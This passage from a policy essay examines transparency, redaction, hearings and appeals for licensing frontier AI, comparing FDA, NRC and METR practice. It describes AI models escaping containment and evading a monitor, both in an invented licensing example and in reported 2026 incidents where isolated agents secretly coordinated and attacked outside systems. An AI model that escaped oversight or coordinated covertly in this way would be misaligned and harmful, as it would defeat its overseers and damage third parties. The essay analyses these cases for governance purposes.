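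In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved and called the release "radical transparency". *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that most were already on the FDA's website. In a larger change that September, the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly, with company names but without trade secrets, confidential commercial information or personal details.

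This lasted about seven months. On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026) explains that the FDA had been deciding what to redact and when to publish without consulting the companies. The petition asked for advance notice and, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*, ten days to object. The FDA paused publication that month and confirmed the pause in July. Within days, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reported, it posted 14 more letters. In October, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), the FDA still promised to be as forthcoming as possible about its scientific reasons. Six weeks later, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program,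 complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped again.

The companies have some reasonable complaints. The petition listed published letters in which the FDA had failed to redact important information, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. DLA Piper adds that a letter about a pending application can show competitors a company's strategy in real time. Ten days' notice would deal with much of this, and the public would lose little.

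The petition is less convincing when it argues that refusal letters can "mislead the public" about drugs that later win approval (Fierce Pharma, *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*). Lurie's figures suggest that companies were already giving the public a misleading account. When the FDA published its refusal of a drug made by Capricor, the company replied publicly that the agency had misinterpreted its data. The FDA had unfairly given Capricor no advance notice, but specialists could now compare the two arguments.

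The legal basis was weak as well. A lawyer quoted in *Expert* (Eglovitch, 2026) argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The agency has proposed a rule to settle the matter, and Marty Makary asked Congress for explicit authority before leaving as commissioner. The American policy relied heavily on him, whereas legislation requires the European agency to publish. An AI licensing statute should require publication from the start.

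Even a prompt and well-redacted refusal letter does not fully explain the decision. The FDA writes it to tell a company what to fix, so it focuses on the faults and need not explain how the agency weighed them against the benefits. RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* reports proposals for a publication deadline and short neutral summaries, which would help. A licensing body for AI could avoid most of the redaction work that worried Gottlieb by writing the public document first and putting secret material in separate annexes.

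### Whether reasons make decisions more acceptable

The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues at the University of Gothenburg have tested whether openness makes people more willing to accept a decision. They used short fictional scenarios about representatives making decisions in schools, and varied how open the decision-making was.

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers who met behind closed doors could make their decisions significantly more acceptable by explaining them carefully afterwards. They call this "transparency in rationale", as opposed to "fishbowl" transparency, in which the public can watch the whole process. Full openness made decisions more acceptable than a closed meeting followed by reasons only when people saw respectful, rational argument. In the later journal version, summarised in The Living Library's *When does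 transparency generate legitimacy*, the researchers call the idea of a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy naive.

The effect may also depend on the policy area. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) proposes this as a partial explanation for why openness made decisions seem less legitimate in some studies. Results about school decisions may not carry over to frontier AI, where the decision is whether to accept a small chance of disaster. The closest application to AI so far, *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020), argues that explanations are the key to perceived legitimacy, but it is about governments using AI to make decisions rather than licensing it.

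These results support licensing bodies deliberating in private and then publishing careful reasons. They are also slightly worrying, because the experiments measured whether people accepted a decision, and people might accept one because its explanation is well written. If so, a careless panel with a good drafter would benefit as much as a careful one. Somebody has to be able to check the reasons against the evidence, and secrecy makes this difficult.

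### Three grounds for secrecy

Applicants and officials have three main grounds for withholding part of a frontier AI file. They differ in who would suffer from publication.

Withholding trade secrets protects the company. If Ferrant has found a cheaper way to train models, publishing the method would give its rivals work that Ferrant paid for, and would make other developers less willing to be frank with the regulator.

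Publishing dangerous technical detail, such as a working jailbreak or the exact steps by which a model attacked a simulated water company, could hurt the public. Ferrant's consent should not settle the matter, because the company might have no commercial objection to publication. The danger often fades, since a jailbreak is much less useful to criminals once Ferrant has fixed the weakness.

National security covers information that would help a hostile state or expose intelligence work, such as a report that foreign hackers had targeted Ferrant's servers. The government usually holds this information, and the applicant may never see it.

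One document can raise all three concerns, so a licensing body should state its reason for withholding each passage rather than mark the whole file confidential. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a similar approach when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that one of the company's models would sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the redactions on four points: their scope, the stated justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

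Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety, a label METR would have broadened to include operational security. METR thought that disclosing any of the five would have disadvantaged Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought part of one passage could safely have been published. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. Readers could therefore accept these redactions without losing much.

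### The METR assessment of November 2026

Redaction was a much bigger problem in METR's next major project at Anthropic, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal test scores, computing data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

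METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, according to its own summary of the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

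METR admitted that this did not allow the public to assess the evidence for itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that people have to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. This is a bigger problem because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might therefore have reached a noticeably different number from the same evidence.

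Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

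Both reasons are plausible, but the first protects Anthropic's business and the second protects everyone else. Anthropic benefits from secrecy in either case, so it is badly placed to judge how far the second reason applies. An outsider could have sorted the redactions by reason. Some figures might have been useful to competitors but harmless to the public, and a regulator could then have weighed the public's interest in them against the commercial cost.

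The assessment was still useful. METR also compared a public risk report that Anthropic issued in August with a private version and other data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers of the public report could not have discovered this on their own, but a reviewer who sees the secret evidence can at least tell them when the published account is misleading.

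Information can also be withheld without a visible redaction. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. A licensing body that checked only redactions would miss such omissions, so its rules also need to cover evidence that applicants or officials leave out of a document.

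### Who should judge each claim

Anthropic made the final decision on what METR could publish, while the FDA made its redactions without consulting the drug companies. A licensing body should consult the company about trade secrets but decide for itself what to withhold, because the company knows what would help its rivals but has an incentive to exaggerate. The company could have ten days to mark passages and explain the harm from publishing them. The body would then decide, and a tribunal could hear urgent appeals. If the company missed the deadline, the body would publish.

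Claims that a detail is too dangerous to publish should be judged by someone with technical expertise and no commercial interest in the outcome. In the UK, AISI's testers are the obvious candidates, because they know what attackers can already do. They would assess whether publishing the detail would give a capable attacker significant extra help. They could set an expiry date on each redaction and review it once the company had fixed the weakness. However, AISI should not judge claims about its own mistakes, because testers can mistake evidence of their own poor work for dangerous detail.

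Ministers and the intelligence agencies are best able to explain a national security risk, but they may also want to hide an embarrassment or help a favoured company. Under UK freedom of information law, a minister can certify that national security requires secrecy, and the person who requested the information can appeal to a tribunal. A licensing statute could use a similar arrangement, with a security-cleared judge reading the passage withheld from the published reasons.

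Secret evidence is also more acceptable as a reason to tighten a licence than as a reason to grant one. If a licensing body approves a model mainly because of evidence that outsiders may not see, the public bears a risk without an explanation. Using secret evidence to tighten a licence avoids this problem, though it may be unfair to an applicant who cannot answer it. The body could therefore require that the evidence open to outside reviewers be enough by itself to justify any approval. It would also have to give applicants at least the gist of any secret evidence used against them.

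### Ferrant's licence in three layers

Under those rules, the licensing body could write its reasons for Ferrant's licence in three layers. The public layer might read as follows. All the figures are invented.

> By seven votes to two, the panel grants Ferrant a two-year licence to sell access to its model through its own servers, but refuses permission to publish the weights. In 400 tests, the model escaped from its enclosure six times, and Ferrant's monitor caught five of the escapes. Testers took 11 hours to find a general-purpose jailbreak, above the panel's minimum of eight. Hospitals and engineering firms in the trial reported large savings in staff time. The strongest evidence against approval is the escape that the monitor missed. No reliable test exists for whether the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The panel accepts these risks because Ferrant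 can shut the model down within an hour. Publishing the weights would remove that protection. The panel has withheld the jailbreak (dangerous detail, confirmed by AISI), Ferrant's training method (trade secret, confirmed by this body) and a threat assessment (national security, confirmed by a judge). The training method did not affect the decision. The threat assessment led the panel to limit which computer systems the model may control. Two members would have refused the licence until Ferrant had improved its monitor and repeated the escape tests.

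The second layer would be for perhaps six security-cleared reviewers from universities and nonprofits. A parliamentary committee could choose them, but neither Ferrant nor the licensing body should. The reviewers would read the 400 transcripts, the test designs and the jailbreak in a secure room, and rerun a sample of the tests. They would then publish a short verdict on whether the public layer was a fair summary. Ferrant could ask a judge to remove a secret from the verdict but could not edit the verdict itself.

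Only the licensing body's staff would see the third layer, which would hold the training method, the details of how Ferrant secures its weights, and the full threat assessment.

| Reader | Can check | Cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts, and whether other applicants faced the same standards | Whether the figures are right or the tests were hard enough |
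| Cleared reviewers | The figures, the difficulty of the tests, and whether the public layer leaves out anything important | The training method, the security of the weights, and the intelligence behind the threat assessment |
| Licensing body | The whole file, including whether Ferrant's account of its training fits the test results | Whatever Ferrant has hidden from the body, and reliably, its own mistakes |

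The public layer would be more useful than it may look. A statistician without clearance could work out from paragraph 2 that six escapes are too few to show how good the monitor is. If it caught five of the six, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from under 1% to about 64%. She could fairly ask why the panel had not insisted on more tests, which was also the minority's complaint.

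She could not tell whether the six escapes were alike. The cleared reviewers might find that five used the same crude trick and that the sixth, which the monitor missed, was far more sophisticated. The monitor would then look much worse than it does from the published figure, because it would have failed the only difficult case. The reviewers could report this in general terms without describing the trick.

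Neither group could test the claim that the training method was irrelevant to the decision. Outsiders have to take that on trust, so the body should keep the third layer as small as it can. The cleared judge could also read a few randomly chosen third-layer files each year and report how often the body withheld too much.

Layered access is workable, at least on a small scale. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to strictly internal. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. Still, every additional reader adds risk. In its list of updates, METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Cleared reviewers of a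 frontier model would attract more determined attackers, which is a good reason to have six reviewers rather than 60 and to have them read the files where they are held.

When Ferrant's model broke out eight months later, anyone could have read in the public layer that the panel knew the monitor had missed an escape, and that two members had wanted more testing. Critics might still have thought the panel reckless, but they would have been arguing about a risk it had knowingly accepted.

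## Public reporting, hearings and rights of challenge

Critics can use the published reasons for Ferrant's licence to judge that one decision, but they would need the licensing body's whole record to judge the body itself. They would need a hearing, an appeal or a court to change a decision.

### What a useful record contains

A licensing body could number each application on arrival and keep a public entry under that number for as long as anyone uses the product. The entry would start with who applied and for what. The body would then add the outcome, the conditions, each breach and the response to it, each incident, and how the product turned out. With all this in one place, a researcher who hears of an incident in 2030 could check whether the body relaxed the relevant condition in 2028.

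| Entry | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Applications received, by type | The base for every other rate |
| Refusals and withdrawals | How often applications fail, including those that staff talked out of the process |
| Conditions and later changes to them | Whether the body loosens licences after the publicity has died down |
| Breaches and the response to each | Whether conditions have any force |
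| Incidents, and the number of products in use | Whether licensed products are getting safer |
| Later outcomes | Whether the approvals were right |

Totals are necessary because a regulator can otherwise pick a flattering figure. Suppose the body receives 30 applications in a year, approves 20 and refuses two, and applicants withdraw the other eight. It could truthfully tell the industry that it refuses only 7% of applications and tell the public that a third fail. Similarly, if incidents rise from six to nine while the number of licensed models doubles from ten to 20, the count rises by half but the rate per model falls from 0.6 to 0.45.

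Reports often give only the number of enforcement actions. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 71 escalated enforcement actions, which it uses for more serious violations, in 2025 and 73 in 2024. The difference is most likely random, since a count of about 72 would typically vary by eight or nine through chance alone. It could also reflect slightly better compliance by plants or slightly less thorough inspections.

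Incident figures can also mislead because an honest company reports more incidents. The licensing body could therefore publish how many incidents the company reported itself and how many came to light some other way. If journalists and customers start finding most of the incidents, companies are probably hiding them. The body should also set publication dates in advance, which would have prevented the HFEA's long silence about births after mitochondrial donation.

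### Open meetings

Some of a regulator's most important work, such as changing its own rules, does not concern any particular application. In the United States, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 lets the public watch some of this work but gives them no right to speak. The Act covers federal agencies headed by a group of members, most of whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. When enough members to take official action deliberate on the agency's business, they must normally do so in public and announce the meeting a week ahead. They can vote to close a meeting on any of ten grounds, including trade secrets, national security and the formal adjudication of a particular case.

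Critics complain that commission members settle matters before their public meetings. The Government in the Sunshine Act makes this fairly easy because it applies only when a quorum is talking together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five seats and needs three commissioners to act, so one commissioner can speak to a second and then to a third, and the three can agree on a result without holding a meeting. Commissioners can also send their assistants to negotiate, or vote in writing. In 1995 a committee of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, concluded that the Act discouraged members from deliberating together. If so, the Act has made decisions worse and done little to make them more visible.

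Members of the public could hear NRC commissioners finalise changes to the agency's procedural rules on 18 November 2025, but had been given no chance to influence the decision. PolicyRisk's *NRC Schedules Last-Minute Teleconference on Rule Changes* (2025) records that the commissioners gave less than a week's notice of the teleconference and that anyone could listen live. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) points out that the agency had not asked for comments first, even though one of the changes affected what it discloses to the public.

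Publishing written votes is a better remedy than requiring every discussion to be public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already posts commissioners' votes on many policy questions, often with their comments. If each member of an AI licensing panel had to explain each vote in two or three sentences, the public would learn more than from a rehearsed meeting, and members could still change their minds in private.

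### Whether disclosure raises trust

Regulators also publish information about the companies they oversee, partly to shame them into improving. *Regulators as Guardians of Trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Bouwman, 2024) found that publishing bad news about companies raised trust in the whole industry rather than lowering it, though the increase was modest and depended on the circumstances.

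An earlier Dutch experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, examined trust in the regulators themselves. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 people about a common enforcement dilemma, whether to impose a sanction or show forbearance. They compared people who received information about the decision with people who did not, and also tested particular kinds of information. They report that openness raised trust overall but that the effect varied by field. Giving the reasons for the decision had a more pronounced effect for only one regulator, the Education Inspectorate.

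A right to information seems to do less on its own to build trust. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin) reports two experiments on whether people trust agencies more when they know about freedom of information law. To the researchers' surprise, knowing about the law tended to make no difference or to go with slightly lower trust.

These experiments measure how people feel after reading a short text in a survey, but most people will never read a regulator's annual report. They also concern enforcement and information rights rather than the approval of a dangerous technology. None of them tests whether people trust the regulators that deserve it. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations raised trust whatever form they took, and suggests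 that people may be responding to the effort of explaining. A more useful experiment would show people the records of a careful regulator and a careless one, and check whether trust rose for the first and fell for the second.

Companies have their own reason to want a regulator that people trust. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms* (2023) reports that people trusted a firm less when the state replaced traditional regulation with a softer form. But when people highly trusted the regulator, their trust in the firm rose even if the regulator relied on the firm's pledges.

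### Appeals against refusals and approvals

Applicants can usually appeal when a regulator turns them down, as they can at the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, but people who object to an approval often cannot. Similarly, in English planning law, a developer can appeal to a planning inspector against a refusal, while neighbours who oppose an approved building can only ask a court to check that the council acted lawfully.

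If applicants can appeal against refusals but objectors cannot appeal against approvals, a busy official has a reason to approve a doubtful application, because a refusal may lead to months of litigation and an approval never does. There are still reasons to treat the two differently. A refusal stops a particular company from doing something it has spent money on, and an open right of appeal would let rivals delay harmless projects. But a right to appeal against approvals is workable. In Ireland, people who commented on a planning application can appeal against its approval. American nuclear law lets objectors join the proceedings even earlier, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants the licence.

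### A contested hearing in the United States

Suppose a company applies to build a reactor beside a river, and a farmer 20 miles downstream thinks it has underestimated the risk of flooding. Once the NRC accepts the application for review, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. People in the farmer's position have normally had 60 days to respond when the reactor application is complex.

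A challenger must first show standing, which means a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. The Atomic Energy Act offers a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected". For a new power reactor, the NRC generally presumes that people living within about 50 miles qualify. A campaign group can qualify through a member who lives nearby. Concern alone is usually not enough for someone who lives on the other side of the country.

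She then needs at least one contention, a specific claim that the application is wrong or incomplete. "Reactors are dangerous" would fail. A stronger one would be that the flood study uses rainfall records ending in 1990 and that, using newer records, the predicted water level is a metre above the emergency pumps. She must support this with documents or an expert from the start, and she cannot use the hearing to challenge the NRC's general rules without a waiver. In proceedings announced since 3 December 2026, she must also name the legal requirement at stake and state whether the company left something out or dealt with it inadequately, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

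The company answers, and the farmer gets a short time to reply. A three-member Licensing Board then decides whether to admit her contention. The NRC draws these boards from a panel that includes lawyers, nuclear physicists and engineers. Board members work for the NRC but not for the staff who review applications. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC's proposal for changing the hearing rules, gives the boards' independence and expertise as reasons for using them.

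If the board admits the contention, the farmer becomes a party to the case. The parties exchange documents and submit written testimony, and the judges usually question the witnesses themselves. The company must prove that its application meets the requirements, so the farmer does not have to prove the reactor is unsafe. The board's decision normally takes effect at once, even if someone appeals to the commissioners. A party can then go to a federal appeals court.

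Obtaining a hearing from the NRC is hard but far from impossible. Over the past 20 years, it granted hearing requests in 60% of the proceedings where people filed them, although it rejected most individual contentions. The NRC has granted eight combined licences to build and operate large reactors, and four of those applications reached a hearing on the evidence.

The test of standing would work badly for AI. The risk from Ferrant's model is not limited to people within 50 miles, since a criminal could use it against any water company in the country. Because the risk is spread across the whole population, a court might conclude that no one is affected enough to object.

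### Canada's hearings

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission lets a wider range of people take part in its public hearings. Someone can intervene if they show an interest in the matter, relevant expertise, or information that may help the Commission decide. Hearings for major licences usually have two parts. The company and the Commission's staff present their cases first, and the public responds some weeks later, after reading them. Intervenors send written submissions and can ask to speak, typically for about ten minutes. The commissioners then question them, the staff and the company. The Commission broadcasts the hearings online and publishes transcripts and its reasons.

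Public hearings can be completed within months. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission held the first part of its hearing on a new type of small reactor at Darlington, Ontario, in October 2024 and the second in January 2025. It licensed construction that April.

Since 2011 the Commission has also run a programme that pays some participants' costs, such as the fee of an independent expert who reviews the safety case. A committee separate from the Commission's staff recommends who should receive the money. Such funding could matter because contested proceedings can be expensive. In the United States, the NRC estimates that under its old rules a petitioner spent about 1,950 hours on a contested proceeding, at an average of $296 an hour, or about $577,000 in total. Even a tenth of that sum would deter most farmers. The estimate is rough, because the agency has no data on petitioners and assumed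 that they work half as many hours as applicants.

Canadian hearings admit intervenors more easily than American ones but give them fewer rights. Intervenors normally cannot cross-examine the company's witnesses, and the Commission can hear 200 people without ruling on any one person's point. In the United States, an admitted contention must be answered. An AI licensing body could combine the two approaches by letting anyone submit a specific, supported claim of error and requiring the panel to rule on it in writing. The body could quickly dismiss duplicates and unsupported claims, and pay for expert help with the few that raised a serious question.

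### Delay, cost and errors found

The NRC has estimated how much working time contested hearings take, assuming 15 contested proceedings a year. The table compares the NRC's old rules with its March 2026 proposal, parts of which it later dropped.

| | Hours per proceeding, old rules | Hours per proceeding, proposal | Yearly cost, old rules | Yearly cost, proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,925 | 3,300 | $27.0m | $22.7m |
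| NRC judges and appeal staff | 4,700 | 3,450 | $11.1m | $8.2m |
| NRC technical staff and lawyers | 4,150 | 3,050 | $9.8m | $7.2m |
| Petitioners | 1,950 | 1,650 | $8.7m | $8.1m |

The old rules therefore cost about $57 million a year, or $3.8 million per proceeding. The NRC expects only five of the 15 proceedings to reach an evidentiary hearing, so the cost is roughly $11 million per hearing. If one such hearing in ten caught an error that the staff had missed, each error caught would cost about $113 million. That would be too much for a drafting mistake but might be worth paying to catch a serious design fault, since the last two large reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, together cost more than $30 billion.

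These figures leave out the cost of delay, which may well be larger. Under the old rules, a ruling on a contention took about three and a half months, and the evidentiary stage took nine months or more. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) criticizes long litigation over issues with little bearing on safety or the environment.

Historical evidence on who caused the delays is mixed. A document on the NRC's website cites a 1981 article by Quirk and Terasawa, who found that reactors entering the licensing process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. Those entering in 1970 were predicted to take more than 12 years. Quirk and Terasawa thought that objectors lengthened the process. But objectors choose the most troubled projects, which would have taken longer anyway. Licensing cases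 between 1966 and 1978 also suggest that delays came mainly from the regulator's staff working through substantive safety and environmental issues.

Hearings have caught some problems. In January 1984 a Licensing Board refused to authorise an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the quality of the plant's construction, an issue that local groups had raised. It authorised the licence later that year, after further inspections. In 2003 another board considered a proposed storage site for spent nuclear fuel in Utah, near a route used by military jets. The company and the NRC's staff thought the risk of a crash was acceptable. The State of Utah disagreed, and the board put the probability at about four times the NRC's limit of one in a million a year. The company eventually got its licence by showing that most crashes would not break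 open the casks.

In both cases the objectors forced the applicant to produce better evidence before it got its licence, although the company in Utah never built its store. We can't tell from two well-known successes how often this happens. Counting the decisions objectors won would also be misleading, because a company may quietly correct its application after someone points out a mistake. To find out whether its hearings are worth the money, a licensing body could record what each admitted claim led to, including any change in the design.

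### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress and the President both decided that the NRC's process was too slow. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to finish any hearings on certain reactor applications within two years of accepting them, and to decide within 25 months. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 set shorter limits of 18 months for new reactors and one year for the continued operation of existing ones. It also required the NRC to streamline its hearings and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

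The NRC's main change to contested hearings, a final rule published on 3 November 2026, is now in force and applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. It creates three tracks: Standard for most applications for reactors without a previously approved design, Focused for licence renewals and most amendments, and Expedited for the simplest changes. The National Law Review reports that the NRC expects Standard and Focused cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and Expedited cases less than six months. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), earlier hearings often took years.

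Most of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. They used to wait until the NRC's staff had finished their technical review, but now they begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, promising that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that determines how long licensing takes. If that proves true, the argument that public challenge delays reactors will be much weaker. Earlier hearings also let objectors raise a fault while the company can still correct it cheaply.

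In exchange, the farmer may have to argue her case before she can read the staff's safety findings. If those findings reveal a new problem after the scheduled completion date, she must meet the stricter test for reopening the record. NRC staff also no longer have to compile a hearing file for the parties. The NRC argued in March that most of this information is on its website anyway, but the farmer may struggle to find it without an experienced lawyer.

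After consulting the public, the agency dropped two proposals. One would have barred non-lawyers from representing groups, and the other would have required the parties to argue the merits before the board had decided whether to admit a contention. The agency did not change the basic tests for standing and for admitting a contention.

The Atomic Energy Act requires hearings for some licences even when nobody objects. These hearings used to take place after the NRC staff's review, to check whether it was adequate. In June 2026 the NRC moved them towards the beginning of the licensing process, with more emphasis on early public participation (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, 2026; ExchangeMonitor, *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner*, 2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear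 Regulatory Commission* had argued that the old hearings added delay without adding safety, and it quotes a former head of the NRC's staff who did not think the formal process was necessary for safety. The new hearings will probably be more useful to local residents, but they cannot check the staff's review because they take place before it.

The NRC is also narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who examine its safety reviews. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee would focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, and the NRC would no longer have to send it licence renewals. The committee would also lose its power to recommend new rules and receive a reply within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless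 the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

The NRC must now decide on reactors by fixed dates, but much of the programme is unfinished. The executive order gave the agency 18 months, until November 2026, to complete its new rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated in September, shows the final rules on radiation protection, environmental review and reactor oversight due in February 2027, three months after that deadline.

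Each change is defensible on its own, but together they reduce several checks at once while the NRC is losing experienced staff. The loss of staff makes mistakes in the NRC's reviews more likely and outside challenges more valuable. The first hearings under the new rules will probably start within months. The NRC could publish how many contentions its boards admit, how many lead to changes, and how often the deadline stops someone from raising a new issue.

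### Courts and legislatures

A court reviewing a licence, such as one for a nuclear reactor, normally asks whether the regulator followed the law, considered the relevant evidence and reached a conclusion that a reasonable body could reach. It does not decide for itself whether the reactor is safe. This is sensible, since judges know less about reactors than the regulator does, but it means that a court can uphold a poor decision because the regulator documented it carefully.

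The right to challenge a licence in court can depend on having been a party to the licensing proceeding. Texas and a local landowner, Fasken, asked the courts to overturn an NRC licence for a nuclear waste store in the west of the state. In *NRC v. Texas*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither could challenge the licence because neither had been a party. Texas had only sent in comments, and the NRC had refused to let Fasken intervene. Someone whom a regulator keeps out of the hearing may therefore be unable to challenge the licence itself, but can ask a court to review the exclusion.

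English courts have been more willing to let campaign groups bring cases. In 1993 Greenpeace challenged permission for radioactive discharges from a new plant at Sellafield. The judge accepted that it had a sufficient interest to bring the case, partly because it had about 2,500 supporters in the area and could present the argument better than they could individually, but he ruled against it on the law. A British AI statute could adopt the same approach to standing by naming the kinds of organisation that may bring a case, such as consumer groups and professional bodies, so that each one doesn't have to prove that it has been harmed itself.

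Legislators can ask the broader questions that courts avoid. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, senators asked whether the NRC could manage risks while cutting staff and speeding up reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told them the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Annual reports rarely contain such warnings, and Crowell gave this one even though the President might now be able to dismiss him.

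A legislature can also overrule its regulator. A reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, made much of the world's supply of medical isotopes. In late 2007 it stayed shut because two of its cooling pumps lacked the backup power required by its licence. Hospitals were running short of isotopes, and in December Canada's Parliament passed an emergency law that let the reactor run for 120 days without the regulator's consent. Members of Parliament may have been right to weigh cancelled scans against a small risk of an accident. If hospitals came to depend on Ferrant's model, the UK Parliament could face similar pressure to overrule a suspension. The licensing statute could at least require ministers to publish the licensing body's safety advice before Parliament votes on doing so.

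## Proposals for licensing frontier AI in the UK

The UK has no statute on frontier AI, and AISI's tests remain voluntary. Nobody has the power to order a suspension, so Parliament has none to overrule. MPs, peers and campaigners have proposed several laws to change this, and the government has added a narrower clause to a cybersecurity bill. Of the six main proposals, only ControlAI's is strictly a licensing scheme, and it contains almost nothing on how the licensing body would answer for its decisions.

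AISI's voluntary access to models was unreliable from the start. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to such tests at a summit in November 2023. Access later improved. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told the Lords that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and that a peer added that the institute had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards. AISI had no power to make Anthropic act on that finding.

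### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from test environments and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The tests were meant to measure the models' hacking skills. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them then carried out the attack.

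Anthropic checked its own tests and found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner rather than to a deliberate escape. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's case therefore looks more like human error than OpenAI's, but both involved break-ins that harmed outsiders. Both incidents happened during testing, so a law that covered only the release of models would not have prevented either.

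The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs on 13 October about the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day and said they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law reports that these companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

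### What would need approval

Under a licensing scheme, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas a power to stop releases lets the company go ahead unless officials act. Suppose a company wants to release 20 models and major updates over two years. A licensing body would have to make 20 decisions and could give reasons for each. A regulator that could only stop releases might do so once. The public would then have one order to read, and could not tell whether the regulator had examined the other 19 releases or had lacked the staff to do so.

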